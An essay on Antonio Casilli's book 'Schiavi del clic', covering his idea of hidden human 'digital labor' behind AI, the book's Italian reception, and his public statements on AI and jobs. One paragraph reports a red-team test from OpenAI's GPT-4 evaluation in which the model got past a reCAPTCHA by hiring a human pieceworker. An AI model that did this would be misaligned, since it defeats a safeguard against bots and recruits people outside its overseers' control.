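# Antonio Casilli's "Schiavi del clic" and his part in the Italian debate on AI and work

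## What does "Schiavi del clic" argue?

*Schiavi del clic* ("Slaves of the Click"), by the Italian sociologist Antonio Casilli, is about the human work behind digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). It argues that AI does not abolish human work. According to Casilli, companies that sell automation still depend on very large numbers of people, but they cut the work into tiny pieces, pay little or nothing for it and keep it out of sight.

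### The author and the edition

Casilli is a full professor of sociology at Télécom Paris, an engineering school, and has run a seminar on digital cultures at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales in Paris since 2007, according to the Nexa Center's biographical page *Antonio Casilli*. He writes in *Who I am* that he co-founded DiPLab, a research programme on platform work, and has done fieldwork in Africa, Europe, Asia and Latin America. His academic affiliation in Italy is with the Nexa Center, which studies the internet and society at the Politecnico di Torino. He became a Faculty Fellow there in June 2017 (Nexa Center, 2017) and a trustee in July 2026 (Nexa Center, 2026).

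The Milan publisher Feltrinelli released *Schiavi del clic* on 17 September 2020, and Casilli announced it the same day (Casilli 2020, *Pubblicazione di 'Schiavi del clic' (Feltrinelli)*). Raffaele Alberto Ventura translated it from *En attendant les robots*, which Éditions du Seuil had published in France in 2019, and the French sociologist Dominique Méda wrote an afterword. The Italian text predates ChatGPT. Casilli did not update the book to cover generative AI until the English edition of January 2025 (Casilli 2025, *My new book Waiting for Robots is out now*).

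The French title and subtitle mean "Waiting for Robots: An Inquiry into Click Work". The title alludes to Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*. Roberto Ciccarelli (2020), who interviewed Casilli for the newspaper *il manifesto* that September, explained that automation, like Godot, never arrives. The Italian edition keeps none of this. Its title refers to the exploited workers, and its subtitle, "Why do we all work for the new capitalism?", includes every reader with a smartphone. The French title therefore presents the book as research on a broken promise, while the Italian title presents it as an accusation. The word "slaves" also overstates the relation Casilli analyses, which is dependence on a platform and applies to bicycle couriers as well as people posting holiday photographs.

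### From data to the postponed robot

*Esperando a los robots*, the Spanish edition of the same book, opens with an intern, called Simon in the book, whom Casilli interviewed in 2017. Simon had joined "SuggEst" (also a pseudonym), a French start-up whose website claimed that its app used machine learning to guess which luxury goods a rich client would like. On his third day he asked why the firm employed no AI engineer, and one of the founders admitted that nobody had built the technology. The app forwarded each request to freelancers in Antananarivo, Madagascar, who searched the client's social media by hand, sometimes from fake profiles, and wrote up a sheet of preferences. Interns in France filled in sheets too.

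Casilli thinks this is a common way of making AI rather than the practice of one dishonest company, and his reasons start from how the technology works. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a program infers regularities from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a program needs a great many more examples than a child, who can learn from very few. Casilli cites Yann LeCun, who said in 2015, when he was head of Facebook's AI research, that recent progress was due less to better methods than to the sudden supply of hundreds of millions of images, texts and sounds.

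People produce those examples, so Casilli objects to the Italian word for data, *dati*, which literally means "things given". Someone takes a photograph, someone else labels it "beach", and a third person deletes the duplicates. For a translation program, annotators go through conversations in two languages and mark which sense of an ambiguous word the speaker meant. This kind of cleaning often takes more labour than any other stage.

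Platforms organise this work cheaply by combining two older business practices, outsourcing and splitting jobs into small operations. Frederick Taylor's followers split jobs among employees inside a factory, whereas platforms split them among people across continents, whom they treat as independent contractors or simply as users. These workers easily become invisible because they are far from the customers, technology firms keep their arrangements confidential, and a product sells better as AI than as a call centre.

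Casilli argues that companies keep promising full automation because the promise attracts investors and disciplines workers. He told Ciccarelli that employers have used the threat of replacement to discipline workers since the economist David Ricardo and other theorists of industrialism introduced the idea in the nineteenth century. In the book, he calls full automation a "hologram" that the makers of digital technology hold up, while users and workers fill the gap between what the software does and what its makers said it would do.

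Casilli's boldest claim, which comes near the end of his argument, is that some tasks escape automation because they are needed to produce it. People must supply data for today's systems because of the way those systems learn. But it doesn't follow that the amount of human work can never shrink, which would need separate evidence.

### Digital labor, platforms and weak automation

The Italian edition defines digital labor as the process of breaking human productive activity into elementary tasks and turning it into data, which goes with the use of AI and machine learning in the economy (p. 38). In 2015, Casilli had defined it much more abstractly, as the absorption of social ties into commerce. He replaced that definition with one that a researcher can check against what happens on a platform. Federico Sofritti of the Università Politecnica delle Marche collected the book's formal definitions,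 with page numbers, in a review for The Lab's Quarterly (2021).

The newer definition describes something that happens to an activity, so it does not refer to a particular occupation. It also does not mention pay, so an unpaid activity can qualify as easily as a paid one.

Casilli keeps the English word "labor" even in Italian. In his Treccani encyclopedia entry *Lavoro digitale*, Casilli (2024) explains that "work" would name a concrete activity, while "labor" names a workforce, a new social group. He traces "digital" to the Latin *digitus* (finger), so digital labor is work that people do with the finger that clicks.

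Casilli defines a platform as a "multi-sided mechanism for algorithmic coordination" (p. 60). Software matches different groups, such as restaurants, couriers and diners, and the company that runs it gains access to their personal data and draws value from them. Casilli argues that a company that sets the prices, ranks the participants and records what they do is managing them, although companies like to present themselves as neutral go-betweens. He also traces the word to seventeenth-century England, where a "platform" was a political or religious programme and radicals such as the Diggers linked it to common ownership. This history matters mainly for the conclusion, where he proposes a digital social income.

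Casilli calls the result "weak automation" (p. 54), a system that looks automatic but cannot run without human contributions. His model for it is a hoax from 1769, when the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Austrian empress Maria Theresa a mannequin in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess. A person hidden in its cabinet made the moves. In 2005 Amazon named a website after the hoax, Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies post small tasks that software does badly and people around the world complete them for a few cents. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, described the service as "artificial artificial intelligence".

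The comparison fits the final customer, who sees only an app that answers. It fits Amazon's clients less well, since Amazon tells them openly that people do the tasks. Casilli knows this and finds the name cynical. When he writes of hidden work, then, he has two situations in mind, that of SuggEst, which lied to its clients, and that of Amazon, which merely lets a programmer call on thousands of people with a line of code and never think about them.

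### Three forms of digital labor

On-demand work is the most familiar form of digital labour, and it is tied to a particular place, as when a Deliveroo rider carries a meal across a city. Casilli focuses on the part of this work that passers-by do not see. By his account, an Uber driver spends less than half of the day driving and the rest on the app, answering messages, correcting routes and maintaining a reputation score. Each trip also leaves records of routes, times and prices, which Uber could use to develop driverless cars. Passengers produce data as well.

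Micro-work consists of online tasks that take from a few seconds to a few minutes. One example, from Bruni's (2021) review in *Digital labour*, is teaching an AI to tell a pedestrian crossing from a zebra's stripes. Others are transcribing receipts, recording short phrases for a voice assistant and removing violent pictures from a social network. Each task pays from less than a cent to a few euros. In Europe and the United States, people do micro-work to supplement their income or get through a period of poverty. Where the average wage is twenty or thirty dollars a month, it can compete with a regular job. Nobody knows how many people do it. The book gives a range from forty million to several hundred million, and Casilli sees this uncertainty as a sign of how well the work is hidden. Such a wide range also limits his argument, because it cannot show how much labour a given AI product needs.

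Networked social labor is the unpaid work of ordinary users, such as posting a photograph on Instagram, tagging a friend or rating a film. By 2024 Casilli had added to these examples the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give ChatGPT's answers, which helps OpenAI improve the model.

Besides the data, a sliding scale of pay links the three forms, which Casilli's 2022 lecture slides label underpaid, micro-paid and unpaid. Micro-work connects the other two because it is paid, like a courier's round, but often involves the same actions as using Facebook. In Indonesia or Bangladesh, workers in "click farms" press "like" on behalf of paying clients for as little as 0.00001 cents a click. Casilli asks what separates a click at that price from an unpaid one. He concedes that users' activity is an extremely controversial category, and whether unpaid use is labour at all became the most obvious target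 for his critics. The price comparison alone does not settle that question, because a click-farm worker clicks to earn money and will stop if the pay stops, while a Facebook user has some other reason to be there.

### What the platforms gain

If users' clicks are work, they should produce something of value. Casilli distinguishes three kinds of value in his chapter of *L'enigma del valore*. The book contains the proceedings of a conference that Effimera, an Italian network of critical researchers, held in Milan on 1 June 2019.

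Qualification value comes from users who sort and judge. Platforms use stars on Airbnb, comments under a video and hashtags on a post to classify content and identify who is reliable, and their services could not function day to day without them. The company can profit from this information without selling it.

Monetisation value is the money a platform makes in the short term. On Uber or a micro-work site, it comes mostly from a commission on each transaction. On a social network, it comes from advertising and from trade in the data advertisers use to choose their targets. Casilli gives the example of a programme in which Facebook matched its records with those of data brokers, firms that compile files on people from public archives, media and shops. This helped to profile the habits of 500 million internet users.

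A company gets automation value by using what people have produced to train AI. This value takes longer to realize, and Casilli treats it as an investment. A single post can yield all three kinds of value. If a user uploads a picture to Instagram with the tags "beach", "Ibiza", "sunshade" and "relax", the tags make the picture easy to find, which is qualification. They also reveal a taste for holidays that an advertiser will pay to know about, and they describe the image precisely enough for a recognition program to learn what a sunshade looks like.

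The scheme explains why a platform might want activity for which it has no immediate buyer. But Casilli gives no method for dividing a company's revenue among the person who tagged the picture, the engineers who wrote the program and the people who looked at the advertisement. Without one, it is hard to say how much any user has lost.

### Prepare, verify, imitate

Casilli's chapter for Armano and colleagues is most concrete about micro-work. It draws on interviews from DiPLab's 2019 study of France, in which he and his co-researchers estimated that the country had 260,000 click workers. The chapter divides these workers' tasks for AI into preparation, verification and imitation.

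Preparation means producing and labelling the examples from which a model learns. A developer who wants an app to play the karaoke version of any song a user names needs a huge number of recordings of people saying song titles. One start-up sold these through a program whose "generate data" button placed an order with micro-workers. They spoke the titles aloud for a few cents, while the developer paid 100, 250 or 500 euros for the batch. In another case, a woman had to draw boxes around tomatoes in photographs of meals. She supposed the work was useful to somebody but did not know why. The pictures were for an app that estimates calories, and the platform had assigned the lettuce to another worker. Casilli calls this alienation in the classic sense, because the worker cannot see what her work is for.

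Casilli argues that AI systems still need people to verify their output after the initial training. Companies keep retraining their systems as they add languages and functions to stay ahead of competitors, and somebody has to catch the mistakes made by systems already on sale. One French micro-worker checked a voice assistant's transcripts against audio clips of five to fifteen seconds, at a rate of more than a hundred tasks an hour, which she could not keep up. In one clip, the speaker said "bien, donne-le moi alors!" ("well, give it to me then!"), perhaps asking for the salt, but the software transcribed it as "Ben Laden le mot alors" ("Bin Laden the word then"). Casilli remarks that in a country with strict anti-terrorism laws, the uncorrected version might have gone to the authorities.

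In imitation, which Simon found at SuggEst, people do the job that the customer believes a machine is doing. Casilli argues that as long as a crowd of click workers is cheaper than a team of specialists, the start-up has no economic reason to build the AI it already claims to own. Some founders plan to automate later and collect data in the meantime. One entrepreneur told the DiPLab researchers that the vast majority of the start-ups he knew relied on human workers, but this was only his impression. The interviews as a whole show that these practices exist, but not how common they are.

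Of the three activities, verification gives Casilli his strongest case for permanent human work, because the need for it comes from errors and social rules as well as cost. Few people would let a program choose a medical treatment unchecked, and European data protection law, as he reads it, forbids leaving certain decisions to a machine. Imitation is less durable because firms use it only while the crowd is cheaper than software, and by Casilli's own reasoning they should give it up once that changes. Preparation changes with every new technique for training models.

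### A worked example: the traffic lights in reCAPTCHA

Most internet users have at some point done a task of this kind without pay. For example, a person opening an account on a website may have to pass a test from reCAPTCHA, a Google service meant to keep out automated programs. She sees a grid of street photographs and must select every square with a traffic light before she can continue.

A user who clicks on the traffic lights in a CAPTCHA gives the website evidence that she is human. She may also be labelling the picture, since clicks that match other people's can be used to teach a computer where the traffic light is. Earlier versions of the test used text in the same way. In the blog post *No CAPTCHA*, Casilli (2014) describes how users who typed out distorted words helped Google digitise books, and how those who read house numbers improved Street View, its collection of street photographs.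 When Google turned to pictures that year, he concluded that users were now training its computer vision. He added that the new version tracked their browsing and gave harder tests to people about whom Google knew too little.

In the book's terms, identifying the light creates qualification value, the browsing data can be sold on as advertising, and the labelled picture can train an AI. Google collects all of this. The website gets protection against automated sign-ups, and the user gets access to a page.

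Casilli's plainest argument for calling reCAPTCHA work is that other people are paid to do the same thing. Labelling pictures is a standard job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and in his view payment is the only difference. In the book he classes reCAPTCHA as unpaid micro-work and uses it to insist that digital labor is above all a relation of dependence between those who design a platform and those who use it. The designer decides what the task is and when it is complete, and the user can only do it or leave. reCAPTCHA is a better example for him than the Facebook "like" because nobody solves these puzzles for fun, so the usual objection that something people enjoy cannot be work doesn't apply.

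*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study by computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, timed more than 3,600 people and found that a picture test took about ten seconds. Assuming 100 million tests a day since 2009, it estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on them, worth at least $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. At that rate one picture test is worth about two cents, which is in the range of micro-work pay. The study values the resulting labels at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion for each sale of the whole set. These figures are rough, because the daily number of tests comes from a 2010 Google help page, and the value of the labels comes from the list price of a Google labelling service, not from any record that Google sold them. A further estimate of $888 billion for tracking cookies deserves no weight, because it counts the full lifetime value of a cookie for every test,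 although one person may take hundreds of tests.

Google denies using reCAPTCHA data for anything except improving reCAPTCHA. *Forget security* reproduces the statement its spokesperson gave to the news site The Register. For the old text tests, this denial is hard to reconcile with Google's own 2009 announcement that it had bought the service, titled "Teaching computers to read". For the street pictures, outsiders can see that users label images and that Google would have a use for the labels, but they cannot see what happens to the labels afterwards.

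The reCAPTCHA example is also dated. Many sites now run a later version that scores visitors invisibly and usually shows them no picture. Since 2 April 2026, Google has also handled the data only on behalf of the websites, to provide the service and keep it secure. A Google employee announced this change in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026). Under those terms, a person who picks out a traffic light today still helps a website and Google's security product, but no longer helps Google's maps or image search.

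## How was the book received in Italy?

Italian Marxists were arguing about users' unpaid online activity before *Schiavi del clic* came out. At the Effimera conference in Milan, fifteen months before the Feltrinelli edition, several of Casilli's fellow speakers had their own theories about what users do for Google and Facebook. They worked in or near post-workerism, a current of Italian Marxism that grew out of the factory struggles of the 1960s. Its thinkers argue that companies now profit from knowledge, communication and daily life outside working hours as well as from work on the job.

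Casilli borrows from this tradition but disagrees with parts of it. In a passage of the Italian edition that Bruni translates, he credits writers such as Antonio Negri and Silvia Federici with understanding how work had spread beyond the firm (p. 31). But he thinks an "excessive faith" in the general intellect, Marx's name for the knowledge a whole society shares, led the tradition's thinkers to underestimate the material conditions of digital work. This difference showed in Milan, where Casilli spent much of his paper on micro-workers, while the economists Carlo Vercellone and Andrea Fumagalli concentrated on the users of Google and Facebook.

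The conference took its title, "The enigma of value", from a 1978 article by the economist Claudio Napoleoni on Marx's theory of value. In that theory, profit comes from work the capitalist does not pay for, so a theorist has to know who is working. The sociologist Federico Chicchi, who opened the day, said this had become hard to tell because it was now hard to say what counts as work. He also took from Napoleoni the idea that exploitation includes everyone's subjection to impersonal economic forces as well as a quantity of unpaid labour. On that view, a Facebook user could have a grievance even if nobody can calculate what she is owed.

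### Three positions on value

Vercellone asks why Facebook and Alphabet, Google's parent company, ranked among the most valuable companies in the world in 2018 with only about 30,000 and 85,000 employees respectively. In the proceedings by Armano and colleagues, he argues that users do the rest of the work. The platform gives them a free service, collects their data and sells advertisers access to them. Since it pays them nothing, he considers them exploited by Marx's standard. He thinks they are also exploited by the standard of mainstream economics, in which a worker's pay should match what her labour adds to output.

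He compares platforms with mining companies. Both take something that existed before they arrived, whether ore or people's conversations, and treat it as a gift of nature. But extracting it takes work, and online the users do that work.

Of the three, Vercellone is closest to Casilli. He cites Casilli for the point that users and micro-workers train the algorithms, and sides with him against Trebor Scholz, Christian Fuchs and Marisol Sandoval, theorists who extend the term "digital labour" to the miners and factory workers involved in making smartphones. Vercellone thinks the term loses its specific meaning when it is used this way. He and Casilli disagree about the word "free". Vercellone keeps the expression "free labor", which the media theorist Tiziana Terranova introduced in 2000, while Casilli prefers "unpaid". Casilli told the conference that "free labor" suited an earlier web, where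 volunteers still ran some spaces themselves, and that applying it to today's platforms takes considerable bad faith.

Fumagalli, with Stefano Lucarelli, Elena Musolino and Giulia Rocchi, looked at how Facebook makes its money. Advertisers choose a target audience and a maximum bid. An automatic auction combines the bid with the ad's relevance and the estimated chance that a user will act on it. Advertisers pay for clicks and other signs of attention, whether or not anybody buys the product. In 2016 advertising brought in $26.89 billion of Facebook's $27.64 billion revenue.

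They want to call what couriers and drivers do "digital work", because they see it as ordinary wage labour with fewer rights, and to keep "digital labour" for people's activity outside working hours that platforms turn into data. Casilli puts both under one heading because couriers produce data too.

They also write that it is difficult to regard Facebook users as exploited workers, because Facebook neither directly organises what users do together nor treats them as people who must work for money. In their account, value arises in two steps. Facebook takes information from the part of people's lives they live online, mostly without their active participation. A paid workforce then organises and combines it, with the help of algorithms, into something advertisers will buy. Facebook's income therefore looks more like a landlord's rent than a factory owner's profit. The chapter is not entirely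 consistent, since it also describes digital labour as a new form of exploitation that goes beyond the wage relation.

Part of this disagreement with Casilli is factual and concerns how far Facebook directs its users. Casilli points out that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter keep testing different versions of their interfaces on members, and that designers plan what users see so that they will rate, sort and compare. This is a loose form of direction, since nobody at Facebook tells users when to post and they lose no income if they don't post.

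Roberto Ciccarelli, a philosopher who also writes for *il manifesto*, was more interested in why people join in so willingly. His chapter is about the "Californian ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's mixture of hippie counterculture and faith in free markets. Ciccarelli argues that people have learned to see themselves as small businesses with "human capital" to invest, so they let platforms profile and rate them in return for goods, profit or status. He therefore objects to Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which he thinks portrays users as too passive.

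Ciccarelli agrees with Casilli that algorithms depend on human labour, and Vercellone quotes Ciccarelli's 2018 book *Forza lavoro* ("Labour Power") on this point. Casilli puts more weight on what companies hide from people, while Ciccarelli emphasises what people want. Ciccarelli's explanation is plausible for an influencer or an Airbnb host, but less so for someone who opens Instagram to see pictures of her nephew.

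### Is using a platform work?

The main objection to counting users as workers is that a Facebook user has promised nothing, receives no pay and can close the app whenever she likes, whereas a wage worker agrees to do what an employer asks because she needs the pay. In Armano and colleagues, Vercellone replies to two versions of this objection that he takes from a 2017 article by the French researcher Sébastien Broca.

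One version holds that users only give off scraps of information, and that the algorithm creates most of the value by collecting them and giving them a meaning that advertisers will pay for. Vercellone answers that an algorithm is a kind of machinery, and that in Marx's theory only living labour creates new value. He adds that supplying raw material has never been a minor job. Nobody would call coal miners marginal to the industrial revolution, and nobody denied that assembly-line workers created value, although engineers had planned their every movement.

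The appeal to Marx will persuade only people who already accept his theory. The comparison with coal miners shows that data matter a great deal, but not that everyone who generates data is working. A shop can learn a lot by counting the people who walk past its window, but those people aren't working for the shop.

Broca also argues that common sense does not call this activity work, and that modern philosophy defines work as conscious and voluntary. Vercellone replies that women's unpaid housework was work even though, for a long time, society and often the women themselves did not recognise it as such.

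He then uses Marx's distinction between two sides of production, making something useful and making a profit for somebody. A person who looks up a recipe on Google or arranges a meeting on Facebook knows she is doing something useful but doesn't see that she is also making a profit for somebody. Charlie Chaplin's factory worker in *Modern Times*, by contrast, feels the drudgery of working for somebody else's ends and no longer sees any use in what he makes.

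Housework is the best argument in this exchange because it shows that people can work without calling it work. It does not show that using Facebook is work. One way to tell is to ask whether somebody else could do the task instead. A family can pay a cook or a childminder, and anyone can pick out the traffic lights in a reCAPTCHA, so both housework and reCAPTCHA count as work by this test. Chatting with a friend does not, because paying a stranger to do it would defeat the purpose of the friendship.

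Even the "like" is a doubtful example of labor. Casilli compares it with the paid clicks of click farms, but click farms can sell likes only as long as they pass for likes from people who weren't paid. Networked social labor therefore seems to be a mixed category, made up of some real tasks, such as labelling and moderating, and a lot of ordinary social life that companies have found a way to record.

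Vercellone argues that Facebook's free service is part of the platform's equipment, like the machines a factory owner provides so that people can work. This is his answer to the objection, which a defender of Facebook might raise, that the service is a form of payment to users. The answer works only if one already thinks that users are workers, because equipment can also serve people who aren't working, as seats do for a cinema audience.

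The sums per user are small. Fumagalli and his co-authors report that Facebook had 1.94 billion monthly users in early 2017, so its entire 2016 revenue comes to about $14 per user. This limits what any one user could hope to get back, though it does not refute the charge of exploitation.

### The academic reviews

Attila Bruni, who teaches the sociology of organisations and technology at the University of Trento, reviewed the book twice. In the journal *Indiscipline* in 2021, he distinguished early, hopeful writers on platforms, who associated them with sharing, cooperation and freedom from work, from later critics, who looked at the conditions of drivers and couriers and wrote about insecurity and outsourcing. Bruni places Casilli among the critics but thinks he adds something new by showing that AI also needs many click workers.

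He likes the way Casilli opens each topic by considering an interpretation he doesn't share before giving his own. He also praises the book for taking sociology to readers outside the universities. He particularly enjoys its vocabulary, which he sets out as a series of equations, such as "sharing economy" equals on-demand work and "automation" equals human work made invisible. These are good slogans, but anyone who accepts the one about automation as a definition can no longer ask whether a particular machine has replaced anybody.

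Bruni (2022) wrote the second review, *Antonio A. Casilli, Slaves of the Click*, in English for an international readership. It appeared in July 2022 in *Tecnoscienza*, an Italian journal of science and technology studies. Bruni reports that Casilli originally meant to call the book "A General Theory of Digital Labor", but his French publisher changed the title. He adds that Casilli expressed doubts about the word "slaves" in his introduction to the Italian edition.

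Bruni also notes that the idea of work seems to fade when the book turns to social media, because many users are content with reputation or plain vanity as their reward. This is close to Broca's objection, but Bruni treats it as an old debate and doesn't pursue it.

Federico Sofritti wrote the longest of the academic reviews for The Lab's Quarterly in 2021, when the pandemic had pushed much of working and private life onto platforms. He values the book as an antidote to triumphant talk about digitalisation, though he adds that criticising the technology does not mean ignoring what it can do for people. He also thinks sociology should give workers something to demand, as Casilli does in the last part of the book.

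Sofritti sees why they might find that difficult. The work is split into such small tasks that workers neither recognise others in the same situation nor feel they depend on one another's skills, so they lack the usual grounds for solidarity.

Sofritti is less cautious than Bruni about users. He includes browsing the web and accepting cookies among the ways everybody keeps the system going, and he does not raise the objection that this might not be work. If accepting cookies counts, almost everything people do online would seem to count too.

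Neither reviewer checks Casilli's numbers. Bruni, citing unnamed estimates, puts the number of click workers worldwide at fifty to a hundred million. Both reviewers are sociologists. An economist would have more reason to ask whether a click creates value, and a labour lawyer to ask whether anything in a platform's terms of use resembles an employment contract. Openly hostile Italian reviews are hard to find, but this doesn't show agreement, because specialists who reject the idea that users work may have seen no reason to review the book.

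### Readers outside the universities

Three days after publication, the left-wing daily *il manifesto* ran an interview with Casilli by Ciccarelli, who in his introduction called the book a landmark of "materialist" (broadly, Marxist) debate that had overturned one of the mystifications of contemporary capitalism. Ciccarelli had spoken at the Milan conference with Casilli the year before, so his praise came from within the circle already discussing these ideas.

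A post on beppegrillo.it, the blog of the comedian who co-founded the Five Star Movement, also recommended the book. In his Milan chapter Ciccarelli had endorsed the description of that movement as "digital populism", and in the *il manifesto* interview Casilli criticised its citizens' income. Much of the post reads like publisher's copy, but it gives the familiar example of the supermarket's self-service checkout and states flatly that automation will never replace a job. The post is good evidence that the book had reached people outside the academic left, though not of how many of them read it.

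Casilli also presented the book at public events in April 2021. One was for the Premio Galileo, a Paduan prize for popular science writing, and the newspaper *Il Gazzettino* printed a summary. *Presentazione “Schiavi del Clic” (Premio Galileo, 7 apr. 2021)* (Casilli, 2021) lists the event but does not mention a shortlisting or an award. His presentation at CUBO, the Bologna cultural centre of the insurance group Unipol, is dated 8 April. Bruni credits the book with two French prizes, the Grand Prix de la Protection Sociale in 2019 and the Prix de l'Écrit Social in 2021.

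## What has Casilli told Italian audiences about AI and jobs, and does the evidence support it?

When *Schiavi del clic* was published, Casilli had been telling Italian newspaper readers for nearly three years that robots were not stealing their jobs. He has since repeated the point in the press, on radio and on television. At first, his examples were mostly couriers, Amazon staff and ordinary users. Since ChatGPT appeared, he has talked mostly about people in countries such as Kenya, Venezuela and Madagascar who prepare data for AI companies.

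### From couriers to data workers

*Workers are the Heart of the Algorithm*, Ciccarelli's (2017) interview with Casilli for *il manifesto*, starts from IKEA's recent firing of two employees in Italy, one in Corsico and one in Bari, who could not fit their lives around the algorithm that managed its staff. Casilli said platforms were bringing back old factory discipline without the security that used to come with it. After a strike at Amazon in Piacenza, he urged unions to look beyond warehouse workers to the micro-workers on Mechanical Turk. He also put consumers on the same footing as couriers, saying that a platform calls people consumers when it doesn't want to pay them and micro-workers when it is willing to pay a little.

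Casilli's argument already included workers abroad, though he gave them more attention later. That May he gave a talk in Milan about micro-workers, mostly in emerging countries, who earned as little as one cent a task, according to the summary in his post *Cottimizzazione e intelligenza artificiale* (2017).

In the *il manifesto* interview of September 2020, Casilli called the "great replacement" of people by robots a lie. More and more people worldwide had a job, he told Ciccarelli, but even more had precarious and atypical work. He also doubted two technologies that the pandemic had made fashionable. Remote work could spread only so far, he said, because many jobs need a physical presence and many homes lack the space. Only 7% of employees in the United States had regularly worked from home before the pandemic, and in several countries the share stayed below 25% even during lockdowns. He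 had campaigned in France against Covid tracing apps, which he thought increased surveillance and were meant to save money on trained staff who trace contacts by interviewing patients. The highest take-up he cited was 27%, in Ireland.

On 24 March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the newspaper *Domani* published an article by Casilli, available in English as *Artificial intelligence doesn’t destroy jobs, it precarizes them* (2023). It responded to *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues that had come out the same week. Casilli called the study largely a marketing tool and pointed out that three of its four authors worked for OpenAI. He wrote that it found about 80% of the workforce could be exposed to the new software. The abstract makes the more modest estimate that about 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and Casilli left out the 10%.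 He also mocked the researchers for using a GPT to study GPTs, without mentioning that they had combined GPT-4's classifications with human judgement.

His main objection is nonetheless sound. Software that can do some of a nurse's tasks, such as filling in forms, does not necessarily eliminate her job, because her employer may give her other work. But the article ends by describing permanent employees giving way to underpaid pieceworkers whom platforms hire and fire. For an employee who has to leave, the job has been destroyed, whatever the headline says. Casilli shows that such pieceworkers exist, including the Kenyans who helped train ChatGPT and the more than ten million people on the Australian platform Appen, but he does not identify any permanent employees they replaced.

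The article's oddest example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. During testing, the model ran into a reCAPTCHA and recruited a pieceworker through an on-demand platform to solve it. Casilli writes that GPT-4 had "escaped its controllers", a dramatic description of a test in which, as he says, people were pushing the model to misbehave. He wonders whether such a system might one day recruit the workers who train other AIs.

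A week later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected to OpenAI's use of personal data to train ChatGPT. In another *il manifesto* interview, on 1 April, Casilli argued that privacy law also protects click workers, paid or unpaid. He announced the interview on the Nexa Center's mailing list, in *ChatGPT, il Garante e il digital labor* (Casilli, 2023). A subscriber replied that the Garante would then have to punish Google for reCAPTCHA too, since even an Italian public register used it, and Casilli answered, "Non dico di no" ("I'm not saying no").

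By June Casilli was writing almost entirely about paid data workers. *Il giro del mondo (in 80 milioni di micro-tasks)* (2023), another of his *il manifesto* articles, begins with Angelica, a 27-year-old Brazilian who earned a few reais by photographing her dog's excrement so that robot vacuum cleaners could learn to avoid it. It also describes Venezuelan families who share computers and accounts to label images for driverless cars, and educated young people in Madagascar who earn about 100 euros a month, too little to live on in the capital.

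The change of examples strengthened his case. His critics could reasonably doubt that a Facebook "like" is labour, but Angelica is clearly working, whatever theory of value one holds. His 2024 entry for the Treccani encyclopedia still includes users, alongside couriers and micro-workers.

On 22 August 2025, "Codice", a programme on the public channel Rai 1, broadcast a report on how people produce AI, including an interview with Casilli recorded at the Nexa Center in Turin. In *Codice parla dei lavoratori dell'IA*, Casilli noted that the programme also interviewed two data workers, Ephantus Kanyugi and Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi. Both were due to speak at INDL-8, the eighth conference of the International Network on Digital Labor, which brought researchers and trade unionists to Bologna. In November, Casilli presented his documentary *In the Belly of AI* on Radio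 Onda Rossa, an independent station in Rome, before a screening in the city.

Le Iene, a popular investigative show, reached a very different public from *il manifesto* or an academic conference. For its report of 11 January 2026, the journalist Nicola Barraco went to Nairobi to meet people who label data and moderate content for multinational companies. Casilli (2026) says in *Watch My Interview on Le Iene* that he explained the economy behind their stories. That July Pasquale Stanzione, the head of the Garante, told Parliament that "clickworkers" directed by algorithms were the new *Quarto Stato*, or Fourth Estate (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, 2026). The phrase recalls Giuseppe Pellizza da Volpedo's famous painting of marching labourers.

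### How many data workers are there?

Casilli gives Italian readers his largest numbers in the Treccani entry. He writes that the University of Oxford estimated in 2021 that 163 million people worked remotely on platforms to create data and content. By 2023, he adds, the World Bank's figure for "online gig work" had risen to 435 million, or 12% of the world's workforce. Together, the figures suggest that the workforce behind AI nearly tripled in two years.

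The Oxford and World Bank figures measure different things. The World Bank describes the Oxford study as one of *registered* online workers, and a person can register on a platform without ever finding work there. The 435 million figure comes from a survey and is the highest estimate in the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*. The estimates start at 154 million and vary with the method and the minimum amount of work a person must do to be counted.

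| Estimate | Where it comes from | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 163 million | Oxford, 2021 | Registered online workers |
| 154 million | World Bank, 2023, from websites and their traffic | Unique registered online gig workers, excluding China |
| 132.5 million | World Bank, 2023, from a survey in 17 countries | "Main" gig workers |
| 435 million | Same survey | Upper bound, with secondary and marginal gig workers added |

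The World Bank defines main gig workers as people who do 10 to 19 hours of gig work a week and earn more than half their income from it, or who do at least 20 hours and earn more than a quarter. Marginal gig workers do less than ten hours a week and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. About 70% of the 435 million are secondary or marginal. The World Bank figure most comparable to Oxford's 163 million is 154 million, which gives no sign of growth, but because the methods differ, it doesn't prove a decline either. The World Bank attributes its higher totals partly to searching more thoroughly for regional platforms and for workers who don't speak English.

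The figures also cover far more than AI work. Online gig work includes freelancing, so they count a graphic designer who finds clients through a website as well as someone who labels traffic lights. Casilli knew this, having commented on the report in *Le Monde* the year before his Treccani entry appeared. In *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, he explained that the category includes both freelancing and micro-tasks (Casilli, 2023).

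The same confusion appeared in August 2026, when he spoke to an American audience. Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* credits him with an estimate of over 160 million people in data work. In the interview, he said there were "probably 160 million persons in 2021" and that the number is now bigger, so the figure is five years old and appears to be Oxford's count of registered workers. The presenter, Nermeen Shaikh, said she was not sure how many of the World Bank's gig workers were data workers. Casilli answered by describing online gig work as small tasks such as captioning images, which leaves out the freelancers, though he also said he was "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's estimates.

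Casilli's own team has interviewed more than 4,000 workers in over 30 countries. The interviews show far more about the work than these totals do, but they aren't enough to estimate a world total. Many millions of people probably do some data work, but no one knows how many do it for AI or for how many hours.

### Does AI still need them?

Casilli tends not to separate three claims: that AI needs people to produce and check its data, that companies hide these people and pay them badly, and that AI is therefore not eliminating jobs. The Treccani entry combines the first and third in one sentence, which says that AI is not replacing human beings but depends on them to exist.

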